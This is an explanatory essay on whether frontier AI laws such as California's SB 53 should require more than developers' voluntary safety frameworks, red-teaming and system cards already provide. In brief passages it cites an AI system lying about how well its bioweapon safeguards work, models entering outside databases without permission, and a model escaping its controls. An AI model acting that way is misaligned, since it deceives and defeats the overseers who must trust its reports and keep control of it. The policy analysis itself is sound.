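# Should AI regulation require more than developers already do voluntarily?

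## Voluntary safety practice and what a law can add to it

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Before any statute required it, these companies began testing their models for dangerous abilities, publishing some of the results, and writing policies on what they will do if a model turns out to be too risky to release. Voluntary practice means safety work that a developer does, or promises to do, without being legally required to.

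Governments have since turned parts of that practice into law. The EU has binding rules for the most advanced models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey of the three by the think tank AEI.

Much of what these laws require resembles what leading developers were already doing, and people draw different conclusions from that. Some want regulation to require what developers would not do on their own. Others would write existing practice into law first and raise the requirements later. Others suspect regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the industry's interest rather than the public's. Still others think governments know too little about the technology to go further yet. Each view assumes something about what a law adds, which is hard to judge without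 knowing what developers did before it.

### What developers do without a law

The central document is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. Much of a typical framework consists of if-then rules. The company picks a capability that would worry it, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. It fixes a threshold for that capability and sets out which safeguards must be in place before a model past the threshold goes any further. Among the recurring parts that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists are conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, a timetable of evaluations, oversight from inside and outside the company, and a procedure for changing the policy itself. (METR is a non-profit that researches the safety of frontier models.)

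Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model has reached a threshold. Testers try to find out how much a model can help with a weapon or a cyberattack, or whether it can copy itself to another computer. In red-teaming, a common form of this testing, they act as attackers and look for ways around the safeguards. Weak testing understates the danger, so METR's list also includes an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities.

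Developers report the results in a system card, sometimes called a model card, which they publish with a model to describe its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. The cards have no common format. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection complained in *SB 53* (2025) that their depth varies widely between developers, which can make some models look safer than others when only the reporting differs.

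Some developers also let independent evaluators test their models or check their safety claims. Without a law, the developer decides who gets access, when, and how much they see. Four developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to open their models to testing before release, but three of them had reportedly not given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024 (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

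### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, records the announcement under the title *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined in September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023).

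The commitments most relevant to later law concern testing and reporting. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming for every major public release within scope, with particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, tool use, control of physical systems, self-replication, and social harms such as bias. They also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its safety evaluations, important limitations and adversarial test results. Other commitments covered the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it), rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and watermarks for AI-generated images and sound.

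Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) reprints the full text of the commitments, which limits their scope and duration. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The White House described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations.

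Even this first round of commitments included existing practices as well as new ones. The law firm WilmerHale pointed out within days, in its memo *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), that many AI companies were already red-teaming their systems.

Ten months later, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which include most of the White House group along with xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai.

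*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) added decision rules to the tests. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how the company chose those thresholds, and state what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, signatories promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

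That last promise is strong in form, but what it requires depends on where each company sets its own thresholds, though the text calls for input from "trusted actors" such as home governments. The passage on outsiders is looser still, since a company must explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and others take part in assessing its risks. Signatories may also change their approach as the science develops, if they publicly explain why.

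The same document, published a year after seven companies made the White House commitments in 2023, restates them almost item by item as "current best practices". At least one of the frameworks also existed already. In the UK government release, OpenAI's Anna Makanju pointed to the Preparedness Framework that the company had adopted the year before. In the same release, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge but thought it would "obviously" need to be accompanied by other regulatory measures, and Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, thought it helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

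### Three things a law can change

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model. According to the law's findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as an industry best practice, but not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

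*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the EU's code as a voluntary tool that developers can use to show they meet the AI Act's binding duties on safety, transparency and copyright. A developer that does not sign the code still has those duties and must prove compliance in some other way.

Lawmakers who start from voluntary practice can change which developers must follow it, whether anyone can enforce it, and how much it requires. These are separate choices, and much of the argument about AI laws comes from treating them as one.

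A statute covers every company that fits its definition, including those that never signed a voluntary pledge and those that would like to withdraw from one. This may be a small group. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that its subject matter would concern about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. But within that group, a law may mainly change the behaviour of companies that lag behind on safety. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, interprets SB 53 as formalising what a few developers such as Anthropic already did and compelling transparency from laboratories that had not followed best practice, such as xAI.

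A law can make a developer's safety commitments enforceable. A developer that breaks a purely voluntary promise mainly risks harm to its reputation. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Shortly before the bill passed, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* said that most of the companies already shared the documents the bill covered, "albeit inconsistently". The article put more weight on the requirement that companies follow them.

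Laws vary in how much they demand. A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish or report its practices, whatever their quality. A substantive standard sets how safe a product or process must be. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that the bill prescribed no particular standards for what developers disclose.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed risk assessments, outside scrutiny, deployment rules tied to assessed risk, and monitoring after release. Developers later promised much of this. The paper, whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, described self-regulation as an important first step that was unlikely to provide enough protection. It also named practices that were barely under way, such as avoiding large jumps in capability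 between model generations and assessing risks before training starts. A law requiring these practices would have gone beyond what developers commonly did at the time.

Codification turns an existing voluntary practice into a legal duty without making it stricter. It changes who must follow the practice and whether anyone can enforce it. This can still add a lot if many developers fall short of the practice now or would otherwise drop it later.

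### How much a rule adds

A small calculation helps here. Suppose developer *i* would make a safety effort of vᵢ if there were no rule, and the rule requires an effort of r. For that developer the rule adds

max(0, r − vᵢ)

which is the shortfall if there is one, and zero if the developer would have done at least as much anyway. Adding this up over all developers gives the effect of the rule. The values of vᵢ are the baseline: what developers would do if the rule did not exist, now or later.

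If three developers, A, B and C, currently score 8, 6 and 2 out of 10 for safety effort, a rule requiring at least 2 adds nothing, since all three already comply. A rule requiring at least 6 adds 4 points, all from C. A rule requiring at least 9 adds 1 point from A, 3 from B and 7 from C, for a total of 11.

The rule at 6 codifies B's practice. The rule at 9 requires more than any developer does. If the developers could not reach 9 with the methods they use when lawmakers adopt the rule, it is also a technology-forcing standard, which they can meet only by finding new methods.

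Now suppose that without a law, competition would have reduced the three efforts to 5, 4 and 1. The rule at 6 then raises A's effort by 1, B's by 2 and C's by 5, for a total of 8. The rule at 2, which added nothing before, now adds 1.

| Level of the rule | Added if efforts stay at 8, 6 and 2 | Added if efforts would fall to 5, 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 9 | 11 | 17 |

How people judge a law therefore depends on the baseline they compare it with. Someone who compares a statute with last year's system cards may conclude that it repeats them, while someone who expects commercial pressure to weaken safety work sees the statute as a minimum standard, even if the two agree about every clause. The baseline could also rise if testing became cheaper and customers began to insist on it. Efforts might then reach 9, 7 and 5 with no law, and the rule at 6 would add only 1.

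If a law holds each developer to its own framework, r differs for each developer. With requirements of 8, 6 and 2, the law adds nothing to present efforts. Against the fallen baseline, it adds 3, 2 and 1, or 6 in total. The common rule at 6 adds more in total but would let A fall to 6, while this law keeps A at 8. The law works only if developers do not weaken their frameworks first.

How much regulation adds to voluntary practice depends on which developers are measured. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter of the EU Code goes "far beyond current industry practices". CSET was comparing the Code with the whole field, in which almost no developer has defined acceptable levels of risk. The gap would be smaller if the Code were compared only with the most careful developer.

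The sum measures effort, which is an imperfect guide to safety. A company can spend heavily on tests that miss the danger, and the step from 2 to 6 may prevent far more harm than the step from 6 to 9, or far less. The sum also counts all developers equally, although four extra points from C matter much more if C has the most capable model of the three than if its models trail well behind the frontier. One could weight each developer by the risk its models pose, but the weights would be as contestable as the baseline. The sum also leaves out the expense and other drawbacks of the rule.

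It also assumes that every developer complies and that none already above the required level lowers its standards. The White House commitments give some reason to doubt the second assumption, because the companies intended them to lapse once regulation covered the same issues. If a rule set at 6 raised C by 4 points but A took it as permission to drop from 8 to 6, the net gain would be 2 points.

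## The case for requiring what developers do not already do

People who want regulation to require more expect developers, left alone, to provide less safety than the public would choose. A law changes outcomes only when it requires something developers would not otherwise do. Lawmakers get few chances to pass a serious AI law, so they should use those chances to require the safety measures developers would leave out.

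Someone can think well of what developers do voluntarily and still want regulation to require more. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano supported responsible scaling policies (RSPs), an idea he had helped to refine. The term is Anthropic's name for its own safety framework and became a common name for such documents. Christiano thought that a very good framework could cut the risk tenfold, but that "the public should demand a higher degree of safety" than developers were likely to volunteer. Even a tenfold cut might leave a 1% risk of extinction, and he found it reasonable to complain that a private company causing such a risk is not "responsible".

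### Why developers would stop short

The economic part of the argument concerns externalities, which are costs that fall on people other than those whose decisions cause them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares many potential harms from AI to pollution and tobacco, where society bears much of the cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, if someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the harm falls on the victim rather than the developer.

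A toy example shows how this leads to too little safety. Suppose a developer chooses a level of safety effort s, each unit of effort costs 1, and the expected harm from its models is 100/s. Counting everyone's costs, including the developer's, the best level is the one that minimises

s + 100/s

which is s = 10, for a total cost of 20. A developer that bears only a share α of the harm will instead minimise

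s + 100α/s

and choose s = 10√α. If it bears a quarter of the harm, it chooses 5, and the total cost to everyone is 25. If it bears 4%, it chooses 2, and the total is 52. The developer in this example is neither careless nor mistaken about the danger. It stops where further effort no longer pays for itself.

The size of α depends partly on liability law. Companies that cannot pay for the damage they cause have less reason to prevent it, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) found little evidence of this problem among major AI developers and suggested that other distortions matter more. For the worst outcomes, a company's ability to pay makes no difference. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, pointed out that nobody would hold a developer liable after human extinction, and described the result as "privatized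 profits but socialized harms".

The comparison with pollution is imperfect, since a catastrophe would also kill a developer's own staff and owners. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the catastrophe strikes every competitor, unlike the usual case in which a third party bears all the harm. The shared danger gives each developer some reason to be careful, but that reason is weak if the developer weighs only its own losses, and weaker if it expects a rival to build the same system anyway.

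Most of this is theory. The 2025 edition of the safety report acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, and more recent work has mainly supplied better theoretical models. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers a provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. Only the agencies pay directly when the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The provider still invests in safety because it can charge more for a safer model. But it must bargain over the fee and gets only part of the gain, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole.

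In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum raises safety investment, but a strict one cuts profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. The model gives a reason to expect a shortfall in voluntary safety investment. However, it leaves out catastrophic risks, the main subject of laws such as SB 53, so it does not indicate how large the shortfall is where it matters most.

A weak rule may even make products less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a company that creates a general-purpose AI and another that adapts it for a particular use. If the law sets a low safety minimum for the second company only, the first can cut its own safety spending, knowing that the second must make up the difference. The final product can then be less safe than it would be without the rule. Suitable minimums for both companies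 avoid this and can leave both better off. Tsoy, who also models competition among the adapting firms, does not find the backfiring effect, so it may depend on the modeling assumptions. Either way, the result concerns rules that leave out the original developer, whereas the frontier AI laws cover it.

### What SB 53 leaves out

In a November 2025 memo, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation applied the argument to California's law. The group called the law a good first step for transparency but listed four things it lacks.

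California's law provides no systematic way to verify that a company does what its framework promises. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. *California's Disclosure Gambit*, a Stanford Law School commentary on the law, adds that the attorney general's office has hundreds of other priorities and that injured people cannot sue under the statute.

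The law also sets no required level of safety. In the memo's example, a large company could say that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company that regrets a commitment can drop it "simply by publishing an updated policy".

A third complaint is about updating the law. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend changes to its definitions every year, and California's legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, so the state can probably update its own law. Congress is much slower, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted any federal law to let an agency adjust which models the law covers and what developers must report.

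Finally, if a company discovers that a model already in use poses a substantial catastrophic risk, SB 53 does not require it to reduce that risk. The group wanted federal experts to have legal authority to act in such an emergency.

The memo's contrast between California and Congress is also the best support for the claim about scarce political effort. If Congress returns to a subject only once in many years, a federal law that copies present practice may keep safety at its current level for a long time. The claim is weaker for a state that can amend its law next year. It also assumes that passing a modest law uses up an opportunity to pass a stricter one, but a modest law might create that opportunity.

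Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) also points out that SB 53 does not stop a developer from releasing a model that fails the developer's own tests. It concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intent".

### The objection to building law on company frameworks

The critics of SB 53 mostly want to add to it, but others doubt that company frameworks are the right basis for regulation. In May 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman posted *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. A commenter there argued that policymakers who thought about AI risks from first principles would plausibly produce something better and stronger than "codify RSPs", which means writing companies' responsible scaling policies into law.

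The commenter accepted that the frameworks might have been an improvement when developers first proposed them, and that they might serve as a minimum standard, but objected to the assumptions a law would inherit from them. A typical framework lets development continue until tests find evidence of danger, on the assumption that developers can then prepare safeguards in time. It also lets company executives decide when the safeguards are good enough. A company may have good reasons to write its own policy this way, but a legislature drafting a new law would have no particular reason to make any of these choices.

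In October 2023, Simeon Campos made a more technical version of the objection in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*. Campos worked on AI standards and had studied safety rules in other dangerous industries. In ordinary risk management, an organisation first decides how much risk is acceptable, in terms of both likelihood and severity. Then it looks systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates each risk, and adds safeguards until the estimates fall below the limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, requires reactor designs to keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

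The AI frameworks named dangerous capabilities but gave no such number, so nobody could say whether the safeguards were sufficient. Campos proposed that every framework carry a warning that governments should not adopt it as public policy, and a link to the policies the company thought would be sufficient. Judging by CSET's 2025 comparison, the Seoul commitments had not closed this gap.

The LessWrong commenter's preferred alternative was the approach in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024). The paper, whose 25 authors are mostly computer scientists, warns that without strong rules companies would reap the rewards of AI while "leaving society to deal with the consequences". It would put the burden of proof on developers. Before taking a high-risk step, a developer would have to present a safety case, a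 structured argument, backed by evidence, that its plans keep the risk within acceptable limits. Regulators would set those limits and employ experts to check the argument.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a developer tests a model for the ability to help make a biological weapon and finds nothing, but the testers suspect they have missed something. A typical framework would let the developer proceed because it has crossed no threshold, but if the developer bore the burden of proof, it would have to wait until it had shown that the model is safe. Such cases are likely to be common because, as Bengio and colleagues pointed out, tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one.

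*Affirmative safety* (2024) describes this idea as normal practice in high-risk industries with mature risk management. A coalition of civil-society groups, whose proposals appear in PYMNTS's *AI Policy Group Says Promising Self-Regulation Is Same Thing as No Regulation*, argued that companies should have to prove that their AI products are not harmful, as drug makers must before they can sell a medicine.

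Supporters of a burden of proof can still use company frameworks. Bengio and colleagues asked developers to publish detailed if-then commitments until regulation was ready, and wanted regulators to draw on the best of them when setting standards for all developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation likewise expected official standards to include best practices that emerge from industry commitments. Unlike people who would simply codify the frameworks, these supporters do not want the frameworks to limit what regulation requires.

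### When a whole industry lags

Courts have long faced a similar question in negligence cases, when they have to decide how much care the law requires of someone whose competitors all take just as little. The best-known American answer comes from a case about two tugboats.

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, met a gale off New Jersey, and each lost its last barge. In an evening broadcast, a government station had forecast strengthening winds, but neither tug received the forecast because the only radios on board were the masters' own and did not work. Four other tows had taken shelter after hearing the milder morning forecast, or something like it.

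According to CaseBriefsCo's *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge held the tug owner partly responsible because radios had become almost universal on such tugs. Judge Learned Hand (1932), in *The Tj Hooper*, upheld the result on appeal but disagreed that radios were almost universal, since only one company supplied them to its tugs. He held that the lack of a general custom did not excuse the owner. He wrote that common practice usually matches reasonable care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" and an industry may never set its own test. Some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

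People who want AI law to go beyond industry practice can draw on this case for the principle that what all developers do is evidence of what is reasonable but does not settle the matter. American courts still cite the case regularly. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a record of later citations, includes a Vermont opinion that discusses a 1974 decision applying the same idea. In that decision, a Washington State court held eye doctors negligent for following the common practice of not routinely testing patients under 40 for glaucoma.

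But the facts of the tugboat case were much easier than those of frontier AI. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and its benefit was obvious. One company already supplied them, so Hand could conclude that it was right and "the others too slack". His remark about universal disregard went further than the case required. The decision held the other companies to the standard of the most careful one, which in AI would resemble codifying the best developer's practice. Later courts have also been cautious, and in 1996 one federal appeals court, also in Go Syfert's record, read the case as meaning that a court should not find a whole industry behind without good reason.

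A negligence ruling also comes after the harm, when the court knows which precaution would have helped. Waiting for a ruling is a poor option when the risk could kill a great many people, but a legislator who acts beforehand has to choose the precaution knowing much less than a court would.

### The gaps and what a rule for each would require

Across these writings, five gaps stand out.

| Gap | Who raises it | What a rule would require |
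|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of safeguards | Americans for Responsible Innovation; Campos | Safeguards that keep risk below a limit set by a regulator, whatever the developer's own framework says |
| Outside checks | Americans for Responsible Innovation; Bengio and colleagues | Audits by independent evaluators, with on-site access to a model's inner workings from the start of its development |
| Internal use of models | Stein-Perlman | Risk assessment and safeguards before a company's own staff put a powerful new model to work |
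| Theft by states | Bengio and colleagues | Security for model weights that can withstand a government's hackers |
| Power to halt | Bengio and colleagues; Americans for Responsible Innovation | Legal authority for a government to stop the development or use of a model until protections are ready |

A model can pose risks when its developer uses it internally, though many people assume that an unreleased model is harmless. Stein-Perlman regretted that the Seoul commitments contained nothing specific about internal use, and thought that much of the risk might come from companies using AI to develop AI. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. A rule that filled the gap would also specify which safeguards are required.

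Developers are closer to filling some of these gaps than others. Some already let outsiders test their models, so requiring outside checks would partly extend an existing practice, although the access that Bengio and colleagues have in mind goes well beyond a short test before release. Security against states is further off. In its 2023 framework, Anthropic aimed to make theft expensive for a state at its next level of models, but left protection against a determined state to a later level. Christiano expected that protection to be extremely difficult. Developers can promise to halt their own work, but only a government can create a public authority with the power to halt it.

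### When a gap justifies a rule

Developers may leave something undone because others would bear the harm, because it costs more than it is worth, because nobody knows how to do it, or because it does not work. Only the first reason supports a rule, and people outside a company cannot always tell which reason applies.

The simplest case is a rule that costs too much. In the toy example, the best level of effort was 10, but a developer that bore a quarter of the harm chose 5, for a total cost of 25. A rule requiring 20 would cut the expected harm to 5 but cost 20 to follow, so the total would still be 25. Society would be no better off, even though the developer had been doing too little. To avoid this, a regulator would have to know roughly how harm falls with effort, and nobody has a good estimate of that for catastrophic risks from AI.

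With the same numbers, moving a developer from 2 to 5 units of safety effort cuts the total cost by 27, while moving it from 5 to 10 cuts it by only 5. If the first units of effort achieve the most, bringing laggards up to ordinary practice could be worth more than pushing everyone past it, even though the externality argument is correct. The opposite holds if safety works only once it is nearly complete. For example, security that stops criminals but not foreign governments leaves the weights exposed to the most capable thieves. One of the main disagreements between the two sides, usually unstated, is whether frontier AI risks are mostly of this second type.

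Sometimes nobody knows how to do what a rule would require. Campos noted that engineers can show that a nuclear plant has a very small chance of causing a large catastrophe, largely because they understand how it works and how it can fail. Nobody, he said, could show the same for a system like GPT-5. A strict burden of proof would therefore act as a ban on such systems until the science improves. Campos accepted this because he thought that being unable to show that a risk is acceptable is a failure in itself. Christiano also thought that governments that shared his view of the risk should already have policies that would often lead to temporary pauses. But someone who thinks the danger is smaller, or the benefits of faster progress are larger, will see a ban or pause as a reason to reject the rule.

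Lawmakers can reduce this problem by choosing what form the duty takes. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) distinguish high-level principles, such as a duty to make frontier AI systems safe and secure, from specific rules, such as a duty to follow a particular testing protocol. A principle lets a regulator demand a result before anyone has settled on a method. But the regulator must then judge whether a developer has achieved that result, which takes expertise that Bengio and colleagues doubted governments could build quickly.

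A required measure may also be useless. A compulsory test that misses the relevant danger would take up safety staff's time and might reassure people who ought to stay worried. Before requiring something no developer does, a regulator should therefore find out why. The best evidence for a rule would be that one developer already takes the precaution at a bearable cost, or that safety staff at several companies want it and say that competition prevents it. Without such evidence, the gap between the rule and current practice shows only that developers and the rule's supporters disagree.

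Always asking for more also gives developers some reason to volunteer less, if they expect each voluntary step to become the starting point for a stricter law. A reader of the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, agreed that voluntary commitments were insufficient but complained that the standard expected of companies kept rising. The reader argued that it is hard to make safety frameworks attractive to companies if critics dismiss them as soon as they appear. Laws that bind all frontier developers equally would reduce this disincentive, because a company that acted first would face no heavier duties than its rivals and would already have done part of the work.

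## The case for writing existing practice into law first

While SB 53 awaited Governor Newsom's signature, Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote in *What They Are Saying* that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". Wiener, the bill's author, was promoting it partly on the grounds that it would require little change from the more careful companies. Anthropic (2025) had endorsed the bill before the final vote for much the same reason, writing that its requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow".

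People who favour codification can agree that developers do less than the public would choose. They disagree with advocates of stricter rules mainly about whether to write existing practice into law first. Companies that already meet a requirement can hardly call it impossible, and once it is law, the state can enforce it and later tighten it.

California's experience gives some support to writing existing practice into law first. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and more demanding bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, which critics called technically infeasible. SB 53 left out that requirement and other disputed provisions, and Newsom signed it, though we can't tell from two bills which change led him to sign.

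### What changes when a promise becomes a duty

Writing existing practice into law could stop careful developers from cutting back on safety. Anthropic argued that without the law, competition could give developers more and more reason to "dial back" their safety work, and what they publish about it, as their models improve. A toy example shows why a company might want a law that binds it. Suppose two developers each decide whether to keep or cut a safety programme, and the first developer's payoffs are as follows.

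| | Rival keeps its programme | Rival cuts its programme |
|---|---|---|
| First developer keeps | 3 | 1 |
| First developer cuts | 4 | 2 |

The first developer gains 1 by cutting its programme, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both cut and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had kept their programmes. A penalty of 2 for cutting makes keeping the programme the better choice. If the rival keeps its programme, a developer now gets 3 by keeping its own and 2 by cutting; if the rival cuts, it gets 1 by keeping and 0 by cutting. Both therefore keep their programmes and get 3 each instead of 2. This works only if developers are really tempted to retreat, even if none has started to, and if the law covers the rivals that matter.

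Under SB 53, a large developer can no longer stop publishing a framework or reporting on new models, but it can still weaken the framework, as the law's critics complained. Anthropic accurately described the level playing field it expected as one "where disclosure is mandatory, not optional".

Writing existing practice into law also binds developers that have done little voluntarily. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores 14 major developers on what they publish. In 2024 the average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about safeguards. Averages this low mean that many companies fall short of the industry's own best practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI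 had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the laws had some effect, but the new frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who makes the decisions.

Legal requirements can also give outsiders somewhat more reason to believe what developers publish. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models or about how it manages them. If a developer's framework promises a particular test before release, but the staff run out of time and the published report implies that the test took place, the company risks a penalty as well as embarrassment. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is modest for companies that can spend more than $100 million on training, so much of the deterrent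 would have to come from the publicity of a state lawsuit.

A penalty for false statements does little if nobody outside the company can detect them. A developer's own employees are best placed to notice a skipped test, and SB 53 protects those who reveal violations of the law or evidence of critical risks. Breaking a voluntary commitment may not be illegal, so an employee who reports it may have little legal basis for the complaint. Writing the commitment into law provides that basis, and employees' reports help enforce it. But Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Protecting fewer people makes the law's other provisions more dependent on companies reporting themselves.

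Finally, writing existing practice into law can produce evidence for later rules. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Wiener's office gave the example of a developer that tests its safeguards against bioweapons and catches the AI system lying about how well they work. The developer must report the lie if it materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Without this requirement, such incidents would mostly stay inside the company. If several developers reported similar incidents, the state could learn which safeguards fail and write a rule about those.

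How much a regulator learns from incident reports depends on their quality. LaRoche (2026) pointed out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation follows or what evidence the developer must keep. A regulator might learn that a model had escaped its controls but never find out how.

### Trust but verify

Bommasani and colleagues, the experts Newsom asked for advice after vetoing SB 1047, make the fullest argument for this approach, though they endorsed no particular bill. They started from what the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evidence dilemma": measures based on thin evidence may turn out useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave no time to act. They therefore favoured policies that generate evidence, such as disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reports. Knowing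 what developers do about safety would also help a government decide whether it needs to do more.

Bommasani and colleagues call the general approach "trust but verify." Developers know more than anyone else about their models, so the law should draw on that knowledge. They also have money at stake, so somebody else should check what they report. The oil industry illustrates both points. Researchers at ExxonMobil forecast global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company's public statements treated climate projections as speculative. Outsiders had no dependable way to learn what the company knew. Bommasani and colleagues added that they were not accusing AI companies of the same conduct, since many have called for transparency themselves.

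Their other main example, tobacco, is awkward for anyone who wants to begin with a mild law. American regulation of cigarettes began in 1966 with a single line on the packet saying that "smoking may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line instead of stronger warnings, such as the skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. Weaker federal rules then overrode state efforts to do more. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that disclosure needs independent verification. Someone who distrusts codification could also conclude that a weak first law can be what an industry wants.

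SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, still saw it as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace then published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how to put such laws into practice. In it, lead writer Scott Singer and his colleagues noted that dangers that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed had since been documented. Models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and had entered outside databases without permission.

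They defended the law as a "critical first step" and thought that it should not be the last. On their list, California still has to

- strengthen the system of people and organisations able to evaluate models and assess developers' claims;
- make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents;
- prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research entirely and may speed up its own progress sharply.

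The list overlaps heavily with the complaints of people who want stricter regulation, but the Carnegie paper presents a working disclosure law as the way to find out how to fill the gaps. Much also depends on decisions the statute leaves open, such as how detailed a framework has to be. If officials insist on detail, the law could require a good deal more than developers do now. California has begun to look at the verification gap. In an order of September 2026, Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, among other things (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

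The Carnegie report is informed advocacy more than an outside evaluation. Singer was also a lead writer of the California report, whose approach the Carnegie report defends. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and helped write the Carnegie one, has since joined Anthropic. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but sceptics would find it more convincing if people less connected to the law or the companies reached some of the same conclusions.

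### Why a regulator might start with principles

Another argument for codifying existing practice is that regulators can learn from it before they write detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues recommended that governments first require developers to follow high-level principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how they do so, and urgently build up expertise. They recommended making the requirements more specific as the regulator learns which practices work.

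A central assumption behind writing existing practice into law first is that a regulator can judge whether a company's practice is adequate more easily than it can write a detailed rule in advance. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help someone make a pathogen, but runs the test without the internet search that paying customers can use. An official who reads the test report can see that the result may understate the danger. To prevent such mistakes with a rule, the official would have had to foresee this one and every other way a test can mislead. A regulator can also compare five developers' methods and ask the developer with the weakest why it does not do what the others do.

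Detailed rules can also become outdated while the science is still developing. A law requiring the best testing protocol of 2023 might have kept safety staff busy with it long after it stopped being suitable for newer models. Schuett and colleagues thought developers were best placed to invent better practices, and a principle leaves them free to do so.
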